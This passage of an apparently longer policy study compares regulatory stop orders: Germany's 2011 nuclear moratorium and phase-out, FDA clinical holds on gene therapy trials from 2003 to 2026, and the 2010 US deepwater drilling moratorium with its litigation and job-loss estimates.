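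The Reactor Safety Commission, an expert panel that advises the environment ministry, reviewed all 17 reactors in about seven weeks, working mainly from the operators' documents. It reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and the loss of power. It found no consistent pattern by age or design, although the older plants did worse on aircraft crashes. Four of them (Biblis A and B, Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg 1) had no demonstrated protection even against a small aircraft. These findings might have supported demands for repairs at particular plants, but they did not show that all eight had to close permanently.

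The government also appointed an ethics commission, which included church leaders and social scientists. It recommended giving up nuclear power within ten years, on the grounds that Germany had less dangerous ways to produce electricity. On 30 June, parliament voted overwhelmingly for a phase-out. The moratorium had expired in June, and none of the eight reactors had restarted when the law took effect in August. The law ended their right to operate and set closing dates for the other nine. Gas shortages after Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures by a few months, to April 2023.

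### The courts and the compensation

RWE, which owned the two Biblis reactors in the state of Hesse, challenged the orders. In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled them unlawful because the state's ministry had not given RWE a hearing beforehand, had not shown that the conditions of section 19(3) were met, and had not properly exercised its discretion. That December the Federal Administrative Court rejected the state's attempt to appeal. The Hesse ruling could not restart the reactors, which parliament had already closed by statute, but it gave RWE a basis for claiming damages.

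Other companies had complied without suing. E.ON later claimed about €380 million for its losses during the moratorium, but a court in Hanover dismissed the claim in 2016 because the company had not challenged the order at the time. An operator that obeys a legally doubtful stop order without challenging it can thus lose its right to compensation.

The phase-out law fared much better in court than the moratorium. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament could bring forward the end of nuclear power, even without new evidence about the safety of German plants, because it could respond to the public's changed view of the risk. But the state owed some companies compensation for electricity allowances promised in 2002 that they could no longer use, and for investments they had made in their reactors between the extension of late 2010 and the moratorium, relying on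 the longer operating lives. Parliament's first attempt at a compensation law failed in the same court in 2020. The following year the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall, a Swedish state company, received €1.4 billion of this and dropped a separate case before an international tribunal.

### What the phase-out cost

The compensation was small compared with the estimated cost to the public. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used a machine-learning model, trained on hourly records of demand, prices and power plant output, to predict how each plant would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. It compared these predictions with what happened up to 2017 and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. It put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70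 per cent of it from some 1,100 additional deaths a year caused by air pollution. The version published in 2022 lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

The hourly records make the estimate of what replaced nuclear power fairly convincing. The estimate of deaths is less certain, because the economists calculated it from pollution levels and general research on how pollution affects health, and its value in money depends on the price put on a life. The comparison also assumes that wind and solar power would have grown just as much without the phase-out. If the phase-out encouraged Germany to build more of them, the true cost was lower.

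Most of this cost came from making the closures permanent. If the eight reactors had restarted in June 2011, the moratorium would have cost about three months of replacement power, and less for Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, which were already offline when it began.

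## FDA holds on gene therapy trials

On 14 January 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped 27 gene therapy trials because two boys in Paris had developed leukaemia after a similar treatment. Gene therapy gives a patient's cells a working copy of a gene. It usually relies on a vector, a virus altered to deliver the gene without spreading. The FDA knew of no similar cases of leukaemia among the several hundred patients in the American trials. Like the NRC in 1979, it had to judge how far a defect found in one place extended to others, but its legal power to act was simpler.

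### How a clinical hold works

American law forbids shipping an unapproved drug across state lines, so anyone who wants to test one in people needs an exemption. To get one, the trial's sponsor, usually a company or research hospital, sends the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND). The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. Because the FDA controls permission to begin, it can also suspend that permission without going to court.

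Section 312.42 of Title 21 of the federal regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR, defines a clinical hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend a running one. In phase 1, the first tests in people, the FDA may impose a hold on any of these grounds:

- Participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators are not qualified.
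- The brochure that describes the drug to investigators is misleading or incomplete.
- The application does not contain enough information to assess the risks.
- A trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women only because the drug might harm their fertility or future children.

In the later phases, which test whether the drug works, the FDA can also order a hold if the trial's design is clearly deficient. The fourth ground, missing data, gives the agency the most freedom because it does not have to show that a drug is dangerous. The FAA, by contrast, wanted data linking two crashes before it would ground the 737 MAX.

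Before ordering a clinical hold, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. The director of the division reviewing the application, or someone acting for the director, can issue the hold by telephone, but the FDA must explain it in writing within 30 days. FDA guidance distinguishes complete holds from partial ones, which stop only some of the work, such as a higher dose. When the agency suspends a running study, the investigators may not enrol anyone new, and they must take current patients off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. Taking patients off the drug does little in gene therapy trials, because doctors cannot remove the gene once they have delivered it.

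To resume a trial, the sponsor must send a complete response to the issues in the hold order. The FDA then has 30 calendar days to lift the hold or explain why it is keeping it. Congress set that deadline in 1997, and the FDA added it to the regulation the following year. If the agency misses the deadline, the sponsor must still wait for permission. A sponsor who disagrees with a hold can ask the reviewing division to reconsider and can propose that outside experts look at the science, but this process stays inside the agency. If a hold lasts a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive.

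Terminating an application is harder than imposing a hold, because the FDA normally has to give notice, allow 30 days for a reply and offer a hearing. A hold can therefore keep a trial stopped for years with fewer safeguards for the sponsor.

Under the regulation, each hold order goes to one sponsor and names the studies it covers, so the FDA has to issue many holds at once to stop a whole class of trials. It can then lift them one at a time.

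### One death and one institute

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. He controlled it with diet and drugs. In September 1999 he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, where doctors infused an altered adenovirus, a relative of viruses that cause colds, into the artery supplying his liver. He died four days later from a severe immune reaction.

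The FDA stopped the trial, along with two liver cancer trials in which the drug company Schering-Plough used a similar method. Its inspectors then found that the institute had treated Gelsinger although his ammonia level was above the trial's limit. The institute had also not promptly reported serious liver side effects in earlier patients, and its consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar vector. In January 2000 the FDA suspended all of the institute's gene therapy trials. The university later ended the institute's work on patients, and in 2005 the institutions involved paid the government about $1 million to settle civil claims.

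The second, wider stop covered trials under the same management, whatever vector they used. This made sense for failures of supervision, which could affect any trial at the institute. But similar failures had also occurred outside Pennsylvania. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, asked other researchers using adenoviruses for their records, it received 691 reports of serious adverse events, of which the researchers had promptly reported only 39. Many of the patients were already very ill, so the total is weak evidence of how dangerous the vectors were, but the failure to report most of the events promptly suggests that the FDA's stop was narrower than the problem it had found.

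The FDA's draft guidance *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2002) later set out how the agency would use holds when investigators seriously broke the rules or submitted false information.

### How a vector can switch on a cancer gene

The Paris trial treated boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID), who lack a working gene for the gamma chain, a protein that immune cells need to receive growth signals. These boys produce almost no T cells, a type of white blood cell, and without treatment most die of infections in early childhood. At the Necker hospital, Alain Fischer and Marina Cavazzana-Calvo took stem cells from the boys' bone marrow, added the missing gene with a vector made from a mouse leukaemia virus, and returned the cells. The trial was well run, and nine of the first 11 patients gained a working immune system.

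The mouse virus is a retrovirus, which inserts its genes into the chromosomes of the cells it enters. The treatment lasts because a cell passes the new gene on each time it divides. But the inserted DNA can end up almost anywhere in the chromosomes, and its two ends contain strong genetic switches that can increase the activity of neighbouring genes as well as the one the doctors added.

In both boys who fell ill, the vector had landed in or beside a gene called LMO2, which is active in blood stem cells and normally turns off as they mature into T cells. The viral switch kept the gene on, and the T cells multiplied out of control.

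Christof von Kalle, who analysed the boys' cells, estimated how often this would happen by chance, according to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Meeting* (2003). An insertion within a stretch of about 30,000 DNA letters could activate LMO2, and the human genome has about 3 billion letters, so one insertion in 100,000 should fall there. The boys received between 2 million and 150 million altered cells. At one insertion per cell, each dose would have contained between 20 and 1,500 dangerous cells. Von Kalle's own estimate was 500 to 1,000.

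By this estimate, every boy probably received some of these cells, but most were well, so the insertion alone could not be enough to cause leukaemia. The second boy's leukaemic cells had other genetic damage, including an extra chromosome. The added gene may also have contributed, since it helps T cells grow. A third boy had cells with insertions near LMO2 but no sign of disease.

The mechanism requires a vector that inserts itself into chromosomes, and cells that survive for years and keep dividing. This suggested that the risk extended to other trials that put retroviruses into blood stem cells, even if they were for AIDS or cancer, but not to trials using adenoviruses of the kind Gelsinger received, which rarely insert themselves.

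### From three trials to thirty

After the first leukaemia case, in the late summer of 2002, the FDA put on hold the three American trials most like the one in Paris, all for forms of SCID. Its advisory panel met on 10 October and could not tell whether the treatment was riskier than the alternatives, according to BioCentury's *Abstinence may not be safer* (2002). The panel advised the agency to let the trials resume with better consent forms and monitoring. Some experts thought the leukaemia might be unrelated to the treatment, because two of the boy's relatives had also had cancer when young.

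Science (2003) reported that the three trials had not restarted when the FDA learned of the second case on 20 December. Fischer had asked colleagues to keep the case confidential until he had spoken to the families. The agency waited 25 days before issuing the 27 further holds. Philip Noguchi, who ran its gene therapy office, said it had wanted to study the risks and benefits first because it knew how much damage the holds would do. Pollack's *Gene Therapy Trials Halted* (2003) also quoted him as seeing "no evidence that the subjects in these 27 trials are actually at risk". The 30 suspended trials were about 15 per cent of all gene therapy trials in the country and half of those using retroviruses.

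A hold protects only people who have not yet been treated, whereas a grounding removes the danger for every passenger at once. The cancers took almost three years to appear, so an earlier hold could not have prevented any from appearing in American patients during those 25 days. But anyone treated during the delay would have carried the risk for years.

The clean American record was weaker evidence of safety than it appeared. Donald Kohn, who ran two of the suspended trials, told Pollack that researchers had put retroviruses into the stem cells of more than 100 American patients without a single such cancer. But most of those treatments had done little or nothing, and if few altered cells survived and multiplied, few could turn cancerous. An American Society of Gene Therapy review of earlier studies also found no sign of the problem in animals, but the added genes had usually given cells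 no growth advantage, and most of the animals had not lived long enough to develop a leukaemia like the French cases.

Other countries chose different boundaries:

| Country | After the first case | After the second case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Held three SCID trials | Held 27 more, then reviewed each |
| France | Held the Paris trial | Kept it on hold until May 2004 |
| Britain | Let the London trial continue | London paused in January 2003, then resumed |
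| Germany | Recommended a hold on all trials using retrovirally altered cells | Decided trial by trial |

Germany imposed the broadest halt, four months before the FDA's, partly because German researchers had seen a similar leukaemia in mice. Britain imposed the narrowest. Japan kept its SCID trials on hold in 2003 but let others proceed, according to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's *RAC minutes* (2003) for June.

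### The advisory meetings of February 2003

Two American committees reviewed the evidence that February. One of them, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which advised the NIH, met on the 10th. A month earlier the NIH had gone further than the FDA and urged researchers to stop putting retroviruses into any blood-forming or immune cells, including mature T cells. The NIH had no power to order this, but hospital review boards tended to treat its advice as binding.

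Several researchers thought the NIH's request was too broad. Steven Rosenberg of the National Cancer Institute said his review board had put off considering a trial that would alter mature T cells. His melanoma patients typically had less than a year to live, so a leukaemia that took three years to develop was not their main concern. Carl June of the University of Pennsylvania had voluntarily stopped an HIV trial, although doctors had followed patients with altered T cells for hundreds of patient-years without seeing a leukaemia. NIH advisers replied that when they wrote the letter, nobody knew which type of cell was responsible. Von Kalle and another researcher pointed out that the Paris preparations were at least 85 per cent stem cells and could not have contained mature T cells, because the boys had none.

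The committee voted 9 to 1 to confine its advice to SCID. It recommended X-SCID gene therapy only for children whose transplants had failed or who had no suitable donor. It found too little evidence to stop other retroviral trials. The vote did not release the 27 trials, because only the FDA could do that (BioWorld, 2003).

The FDA's own panel met on 28 February and voted 19 to 1 to let other stem cell trials proceed where patients had no acceptable alternative. According to Tufts Journal's *Gene therapy*, its members agreed unanimously that the X-SCID trials should wait 18 months to two years, except for children who would otherwise die. Pink Sheet's *Stem Cell Retroviral Gene Therapy Trials May Proceed On Case-By-Case Basis* reported that the 27 trials could resume case by case, and that sponsors would have to warn participants about the cancers and monitor them for leukaemia.

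The hold had no single end date, because each sponsor had to satisfy the FDA about its own trial. Reviewers could weigh how long the patients were likely to live, how long the altered cells would last and whether the added gene helped those cells multiply. This case-by-case review made the breadth of the original hold easier to defend. The FDA had quickly stopped a roughly defined group of trials, then sorted them using details it could not have checked for all 27 in so little time.

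### The third French case

France let the Paris trial restart in May 2004 with smaller doses of cells and new eligibility rules, including one on age. Age had seemed important because the first two boys to fall ill were the youngest, treated at one and three months. Doctors had treated one new patient when, on 18 January 2005, they notified the regulator of a third case, in a boy treated at nine months, according to Afssaps' *3rd complication case in DICS X gene therapy clinical trial* (2005). One of the first two boys had died the previous October. The investigators stopped the trial again, with the regulator's agreement.

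The age rule was based on a pattern in two patients, and the third did not fit it. The restart also came too early to allow for the delay before the disease appeared. The third patient, a boy treated in April 2002, fell ill 33 months later, almost exactly two years after the American panel had asked for a wait of up to two years. A restart at the end of that period would have come just after his diagnosis.

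The FDA stopped three American SCID trials after the third case. Researchers had also reported that one of 42 monkeys given a similar treatment had died of cancer. In March 2005 the agency's advisers recommended that one of the three trials resume, according to California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Resumption of One of Three Suspended Gene Therapy*. They again advised reserving X-SCID gene therapy for children without an alternative.

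Britain reviewed its London trial but let it continue. In 2003 its experts had declined to say that a transplant from a half-matched donor, usually a parent, should always come before gene therapy. They preferred to decide case by case, based on the child's condition and the likely results of the available treatments. In December 2007 the London team reported that a boy in the trial had developed leukaemia. He recovered after chemotherapy. He had received the gene therapy about two years before the report, after the first three French cases. Stopping the trial after those cases would have spared him the cancer, though he would still have needed another treatment for his immune disorder.

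### Cured, ill and dead

By the usual count, doctors treated 20 boys in the two trials, ten in each city, although the French regulator counted slightly more in Paris. About 17 gained a lasting immune system. At least five developed leukaemia, four of them in Paris. One of the five died and the others went into remission. All but one or two of the boys were alive about a decade after treatment.

Later trials help show whether the FDA halted the right class of trials. In the mid-2000s, German doctors used retroviruses to modify the stem cells of ten boys with Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome, another immune disorder, and seven developed leukaemia. Two men treated in Germany in 2004 for chronic granulomatous disease, which weakens white blood cells, developed a precursor of leukaemia. In both groups the vector had switched on cancer genes. Neither disease closely resembles X-SCID, so a hold limited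 to SCID would not have covered trials for either one.

But the risk varied widely. Dozens of children received similar vectors for ADA-SCID, an immune disorder with a different genetic cause, and doctors have reported only one leukaemia among them. The researchers who objected to the NIH's request were largely right about mature T cells. These cells became the basis of CAR-T therapy, which alters a patient's T cells to attack cancer. By the end of 2023 the FDA knew of 22 T-cell cancers after more than 27,000 doses in the United States. It put a warning on the whole class of products and left them on sale.

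Researchers also changed the vectors, removing the strong switches from the ends of the virus and using a weaker one inside it to run the added gene. This design is called self-inactivating. In an international trial reported in 2014, nine boys with X-SCID received such a vector. Seven gained working T cells, and none had developed leukaemia after one to three years. One boy died of an infection he already had. Other researchers used lentiviruses, a group of retroviruses that includes HIV and is less likely to insert itself near the start of a gene. Doctors at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis reported in 2019 that all eight infants they treated with a lentiviral vector gained T cells.

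Lentiviral gene therapies can still cause blood cancer if the virus carries a strong promoter, a DNA sequence that switches genes on. Skysona, a lentiviral treatment for the brain disease adrenoleukodystrophy, uses such a promoter, and by 2025 ten of the 67 boys in its trials had developed blood cancers. The FDA approved Skysona in 2022 and has since limited it to boys without a matched transplant donor.

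### Withholding treatment from dying children

The main objection to the holds was that X-SCID kills children and the treatment usually worked. Leukaemia is often curable, and a child could die of an infection while waiting for a safer trial. Eve Lapin, two of whose three sons had adrenoleukodystrophy, told the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in March 2003 that she feared gene therapy would become a last resort for rare diseases. She argued that the standard treatment, a bone marrow transplant, was itself risky and that parents did not expect a perfect substitute (Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee minutes, 2003).

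A team at Duke University had reported in 1999 that 78 per cent of SCID infants given transplants from half-matched donors survived, and that almost all did if the transplant came in the first month of life. In a European survey covering three decades, only about half of the SCID patients with mismatched donors were alive after three years, though survival had improved over time. The gap between American and European results probably explains much of the disagreement between the American and British committees, because delaying gene therapy did a child less harm where the alternative was better.

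A second reply was that consent does not make an unreasonable risk acceptable, as Dale Hammerschmidt, an expert on research ethics, told the February meeting. Infants cannot consent, and American rules on research with children allow a risky trial only when no available treatment offers a better balance of benefit and risk. Richard Junghans, a cancer researcher, wanted dying adults to have the right to choose, but he reminded the committee that early trials exist to produce knowledge and will probably not help the people in them.

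That last argument does not fit X-SCID well, since the Paris trial had clearly helped most of its patients. The objection was very strong for a child whose transplant had failed, and both American committees accepted it by making an exception. The hold was reasonable for a newborn with a parent willing to donate. Nearly all of the 20 boys survived, which makes gene therapy look at least as good as the half-matched transplants of the time. But in 2003 nobody could tell whether a quarter of patients would eventually develop leukaemia, as happened with X-SCID, or a much higher share, as later happened with Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome.

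### Sarepta and the limits of a hold

A clinical hold applies only to experimental use. In 2025 the FDA learned that its position was much weaker with a product already on sale.

Sarepta Therapeutics makes Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys boys' muscles. The therapy delivers a gene using an adeno-associated virus, a small virus that mostly stays outside the chromosomes. By June 2024 the FDA had fully approved Elevidys for patients aged four and over who could walk, and provisionally for those who could not. Two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys in the first half of 2025. A 51-year-old man then died in a trial of another Sarepta therapy, for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy.

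On Friday 18 July the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on hold. It also asked the company to stop shipping Elevidys, and Sarepta refused. The agency grouped the three deaths because all the patients had received the same type of virus, AAVrh74. Sarepta answered that the man had a different disease and had received a different product, made by a different process and given at a different dose (Sarepta (2025)). It saw no new danger to patients who could walk and said it would keep supplying them. BioSpace's *Sarepta Stands Ground Against HHS Request To Stop Elevidys Shipments* reports that the company called the request informal and said it had first heard of it through the press.

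The FDA could have moved to suspend the product's licence, but that procedure is more demanding and gives the company a right to a hearing. The refusal, which AP called highly unusual, lasted three days. On Monday evening Sarepta agreed to pause all American shipments from the end of the following day. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, said the company needed a "positive working relationship" with the agency, as Beaney reported in *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure* (2025). The FDA would also decide on Sarepta's other products, so its request had much of the force of an order, as Prime Minister Kan's request had at Hamaoka.

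The pause in Elevidys shipments was short. An eight-year-old boy in Brazil had also died after receiving the treatment, which raised the possibility that younger patients were in danger. Investigators concluded that the treatment had not caused his death, and on 28 July the FDA recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk. Shipments for other patients stayed on hold, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025).

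The next day Vinay Prasad, the FDA official responsible for gene therapies, resigned. Press reports said the White House had forced him out after a campaign by the activist Laura Loomer and other critics, some angry about Elevidys. He returned less than two weeks later. The finding from Brazil gave the FDA a medical reason to reverse itself, so the timing alone does not prove that politicians ordered the reversal. Still, the episode shows that an official who stops a popular treatment may lose his job within days, a risk that the division directors who sign ordinary holds seldom face.

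In November 2025 the FDA limited the approved use of Elevidys to patients who can walk and added its strongest warning about liver failure. The new restriction was close to the limit Sarepta had set on its own shipments in July, although the company had also sold the product for patients who could not walk until the second teenager died.

Prasad had left again by June 2026, when the head of the FDA's gene therapy review office also left. Karim Mikhail, acting director of the centre that oversees the office, took over an office that had become the focus of disputes about how flexible the agency should be, as Gardner reported in *Top FDA gene and cell therapy regulator to step down* (2026).

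### Holds in 2026

The holds reported in 2026 have covered individual companies' products, and none has matched the scale of the FDA's action in January 2003. In August the FDA stopped testing of Regenxbio's treatment for Hunter syndrome, an inherited disorder that damages the brain and other organs, after investigators found masses on the spines of five patients. It was the programme's second hold of the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*).

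Companies making CAR-T therapies have often stopped work without waiting for an FDA order. In August Novartis ended development of a CAR-T therapy for several autoimmune diseases because of side effects, and Bristol Myers Squibb voluntarily paused a similar programme (Wu, *Novartis, Bristol Myers pause autoimmune CAR-T trials due to safety concerns*, 2026). Gilead voluntarily paused two lymphoma trials, which were under a partial clinical hold by late October (Gibney, *Gilead reveals partial clinical hold on 2 CAR-T cell therapy trials*, 2026).

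In November Novartis confirmed nine reports of tumours in patients who had received Zolgensma, its approved gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy. McKenzie (2026), in *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*, reports that patients' advocates were raising the alarm on social media as they heard of the cases from their doctors. Doctors have given Zolgensma to several thousand children, and the reports do not establish that the treatment caused the tumours. But Zolgensma and Regenxbio's therapy use the same type of adeno-associated virus, AAV9. If investigators trace the tumours to the virus, the FDA will again have to decide whether to treat therapies that share a vector as one class. A clinical hold would apply only to products still in trials.

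## The 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling

Companies hurt by the 2010 halt to deepwater oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico challenged it in court, rather than inside the agency as sponsors do when they object to an FDA hold. A federal judge blocked the order within four weeks. The US Interior Department then issued a second order with the same effect and a much fuller explanation. No court decided whether the second order was lawful.

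The moratorium followed the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon on 20 April 2010, which killed 11 workers. The floating rig was finishing a well for BP about 50 miles off Louisiana, in nearly 5,000 feet of water. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting rams on the seabed, failed to seal the well. Oil flowed into the Gulf for almost three months.

### A report in thirty days

On 30 April President Barack Obama gave the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, 30 days to report on what new precautions offshore drilling needed. About a week later Salazar stopped permits for new offshore wells until the report was ready. He published it on 27 May, with 22 safety recommendations. The executive summary, but not the body of the report, also recommended a six-month ban on permits for new wells drilled from floating rigs and an immediate stop to the 33 such wells already under way. At least 19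 companies besides BP were running deepwater rigs.

Under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the Interior Department may suspend any drilling that threatens serious, irreparable or immediate harm to life, property or the environment. Salazar declared in a one-page order, *Suspension of Outer Continental Shelf (OCS) Drilling of New Deepwater Wells* (2010), that new deepwater wells posed such a threat. He did not explain why the halt should last six months or define deep water. Two days later the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), set the threshold at 500 feet. Wells already producing oil could continue, but crews in the middle of drilling had to stop at the first safe point.

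### The engineers who had not agreed

Salazar had wanted outside experts to review the safety recommendations and the summary to stress that they had done so. Seven engineers chosen through the National Academy of Engineering and others from industry and universities commented on a draft. In the published summary, the sentence about their peer review came right after the call to stop drilling. Eight of the reviewers said publicly that they did not support a blanket six-month halt.

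The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) traced the wording through emails sent overnight. At 11:38 p.m. on 26 May, Steve Black, Salazar's counsellor, sent the White House a draft that discussed the moratorium on the first page and the peer review on the second, below the list of safety recommendations. At 2:13 a.m., an aide to Carol Browner, the president's energy adviser, sent back two edited versions that placed these passages together. Black read the final text and saw nothing wrong with it.

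Interior officials told the investigators that they had not meant to mislead anyone. Of the three reviewers whose interviews the inspector general described, two accepted that it was a mistake and the third said he did not know. The department had apologised in writing on 3 June. Mary Kendall, the acting inspector general, concluded that the department had "not definitively violated" the federal law on the quality of official information, as Occupational Health & Safety's *New Debate Over Administration's Gulf Drilling Ban* (2010) reported.

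The reviewers were open to some kind of halt. Two of them told investigators they were trying to help the department design a moratorium based on sound engineering. According to the judge who later heard the case, the draft they had seen proposed a halt only for exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. One of Black's staff, however, recalled no discussion of a six-month moratorium with the reviewers. The department could probably have got the reviewers' support for a narrower halt if it had asked.

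### What the judge found missing

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply vessels for deepwater rigs, sued on 7 June, and about 40 other companies joined the suit. Judge Martin Feldman granted a preliminary injunction on 22 June, which meant he thought the companies were likely to win the case. American courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". A judge may not replace the agency's judgement with his own, but the agency has to show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

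In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), Judge Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana accepted that the thirty-day report justified new safety rules. But he found that the report dealt only with BP and the Deepwater Horizon, and that the department had not analysed the danger from the other 33 rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion. The department had also not explained how long the new safety measures would take, so nothing supported the six-month length. The report discussed the risks of drilling in water deeper than 1,000 feet but never mentioned the moratorium's 500-foot threshold. Feldman also saw no sign that Salazar had considered a milder alternative, such as suspending each rig until it met the new rules.

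Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Aviation regulators have repeatedly answered yes for aircraft of the same type, because they share a design. The deepwater rigs did not share a design, so the department needed to identify something else they had in common.

The Interior Department had some evidence of a wider problem in its files. In one study, the rams meant to cut through the drill pipe and close the well had failed on three of six rigs tested. In a follow-up, 7.5 per cent of 214 pipe samples did not shear below the test pressure. Feldman could not see how these results supported a ban starting at 500 feet, and he was right that the department had not explained this. But he gave the tests too little weight, because they concerned the last barrier against a blowout and suggested that the weakness was not confined to one rig.

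The rigs stayed idle despite the injunction. On the day it was granted, Salazar announced that he would issue a new order. Six days later one of his assistant secretaries repeated this at a meeting with industry representatives, and an executive there took it as a warning not to spend money on restarting. On 8 July an appeals court refused to suspend the injunction because the department had not shown that any of the rigs was about to drill.

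### The second order

On 12 July, Salazar replaced the first order with a 22-page Interior Department document, *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*. The new suspension stopped essentially the same drilling and was set to end on 30 November, about when the first would have ended. This time he gave three reasons and presented each as sufficient by itself.

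One reason for the moratorium was that nobody yet knew why the well had blown out. The failed blowout preventer was still on the seabed, where investigators could not examine it. Only a few companies made these devices, mostly from standard parts, and tests had just found faults in the ones on BP's relief wells. Salazar argued that not knowing the cause was an unacceptable risk, because other crews might be doing whatever had caused the accident.

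He also argued that the industry could not stop a deepwater blowout once it began. After more than 80 days BP had still not contained its well, and oil executives had told Congress that many of the methods it tried were improvised. Finally, the clean-up had taken nearly all the available equipment, leaving little for a second spill. In March BP had claimed it could remove 491,721 barrels of oil a day from the water, but its skimmers were averaging fewer than 900.

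These last two reasons applied to every operator, however good its safety record, so Salazar could answer Feldman's main objection without showing that the other rigs were defective. Of 29 rigs inspected after the explosion, 27 had no violations, but Salazar pointed out that the Deepwater Horizon had also passed its most recent inspections. He dropped the 500-foot line and instead halted drilling on wells that used a blowout preventer on the seabed or on a floating rig. He tied the end date to the schedule for new rules, the expected sealing of BP's well and the end of the hurricane season.

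Salazar also listed the alternatives he had rejected. He would have liked to release operators from the moratorium early if they met certain criteria, but said he did not know enough to write the criteria. He turned down the industry's proposal to exempt lower-risk wells, such as those drilled into reservoirs companies already knew.

The department said it had relied on 618 new documents for the second order, but Feldman noted on 1 September that nearly every statement in that order had a basis in material available before the first. This is a poor argument against the second order but a serious criticism of the first, because Salazar had most of the evidence in May and did not set it out.

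### How drilling resumed

BP contained the well on 15 July and sealed it for good on 19 September. On 12 October, seven weeks early, Salazar ended the halt in the Interior Department's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*. Before drilling, each operator now had to meet several requirements:

- It had to follow new rules on well design, drilling fluids and the testing of wells and blowout preventers.
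- Its chief executive had to certify that it complied with all the regulations.
- It had to show written, enforceable commitments that equipment to contain a blowout would be available promptly.
- Its rig had to undergo an inspection, including a check on the testing of the blowout preventer.

Operators also had a year to adopt a formal system for managing safety and environmental risks. The major oil companies promised $1 billion for shared containment equipment.

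The government also reorganized the regulator. MMS had leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and policed their safety, which gave it an interest in keeping them drilling. Its director left at Salazar's request on the day Salazar published the thirty-day report. Salazar moved the collection of payments to a separate office in October 2010. A year later he split the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. Japan separated its nuclear regulator from the ministry that promoted nuclear power in 2012, for much the same reason.

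Permits did not follow immediately. The lawyer Adam Feinberg argued that the new requirements were unclear and unlawfully issued, and that they effectively extended the moratorium by four and a half months, to late February 2011. Salazar's memorandum supports part of this complaint. When the department lifted the ban, one of its conditions was that operators prove they had containment equipment available, but it was still working out how they could do so and expected to finish "in the near future".

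### The contempt ruling

Hornbeck's suit challenged only the first order, and it became moot when Salazar lifted the second. Hornbeck then asked for its legal costs, arguing that the department had defied the injunction. Feldman agreed and held the department in contempt in February 2011 (ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011)). He later approved about $530,000 in fees and costs.

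An appeals panel reversed Judge Feldman by two votes to one. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, Judge Leslie Southwick (2013) accepted that the Interior Department had intended from the start to restore the moratorium. But he wrote that Feldman had blocked the first moratorium only for a "procedural failure to explain", and that the injunction did not forbid a new one, even an identical one. Southwick added that the case would have been very different if Feldman had ruled that the department lacked the legal power to stop all drilling. Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented, warning that the decision could encourage parties to find creative ways around court orders.

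An agency that loses in court because it justified its order poorly can therefore try again with better reasons, and operators may stay idle while it does. A victory like Hornbeck's then does little for a company that wants to work, and officials have less reason to explain themselves properly the first time.

### How many jobs?

Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana called the moratorium "a second economic disaster", according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, an account by the president's commission on the spill. Estimates of the jobs at stake in the Gulf states differed more than sevenfold:

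| Estimate | Gulf jobs lost |
|---|---|
| Mason, July 2010 | 8,169 |
| Interior Department, preliminary | 23,000 |
| Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association | 30,000 to 46,000 |
| Government economists, September 2010 | 8,000 to 12,000 |
| Mason's second study, September 2010 | 19,536 |
| Hale, 2018 | About 60,000 |

The government economists published their method in *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010). They interviewed companies that knew about more than half of the larger floating rigs and estimated that, on average, 31 of the Gulf's 46 working deepwater rigs would be idle during the six months. They expected about 2,000 of the 9,700 rig workers to be laid off or leave the region, and spending to fall by $1.8 billion. They assumed that every $92,136 of spending supported one job for a year, then counted only 40 to 60 per cent of the resulting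 job losses, because employers keep skilled workers during a short stop and BP was spending heavily on the clean-up.

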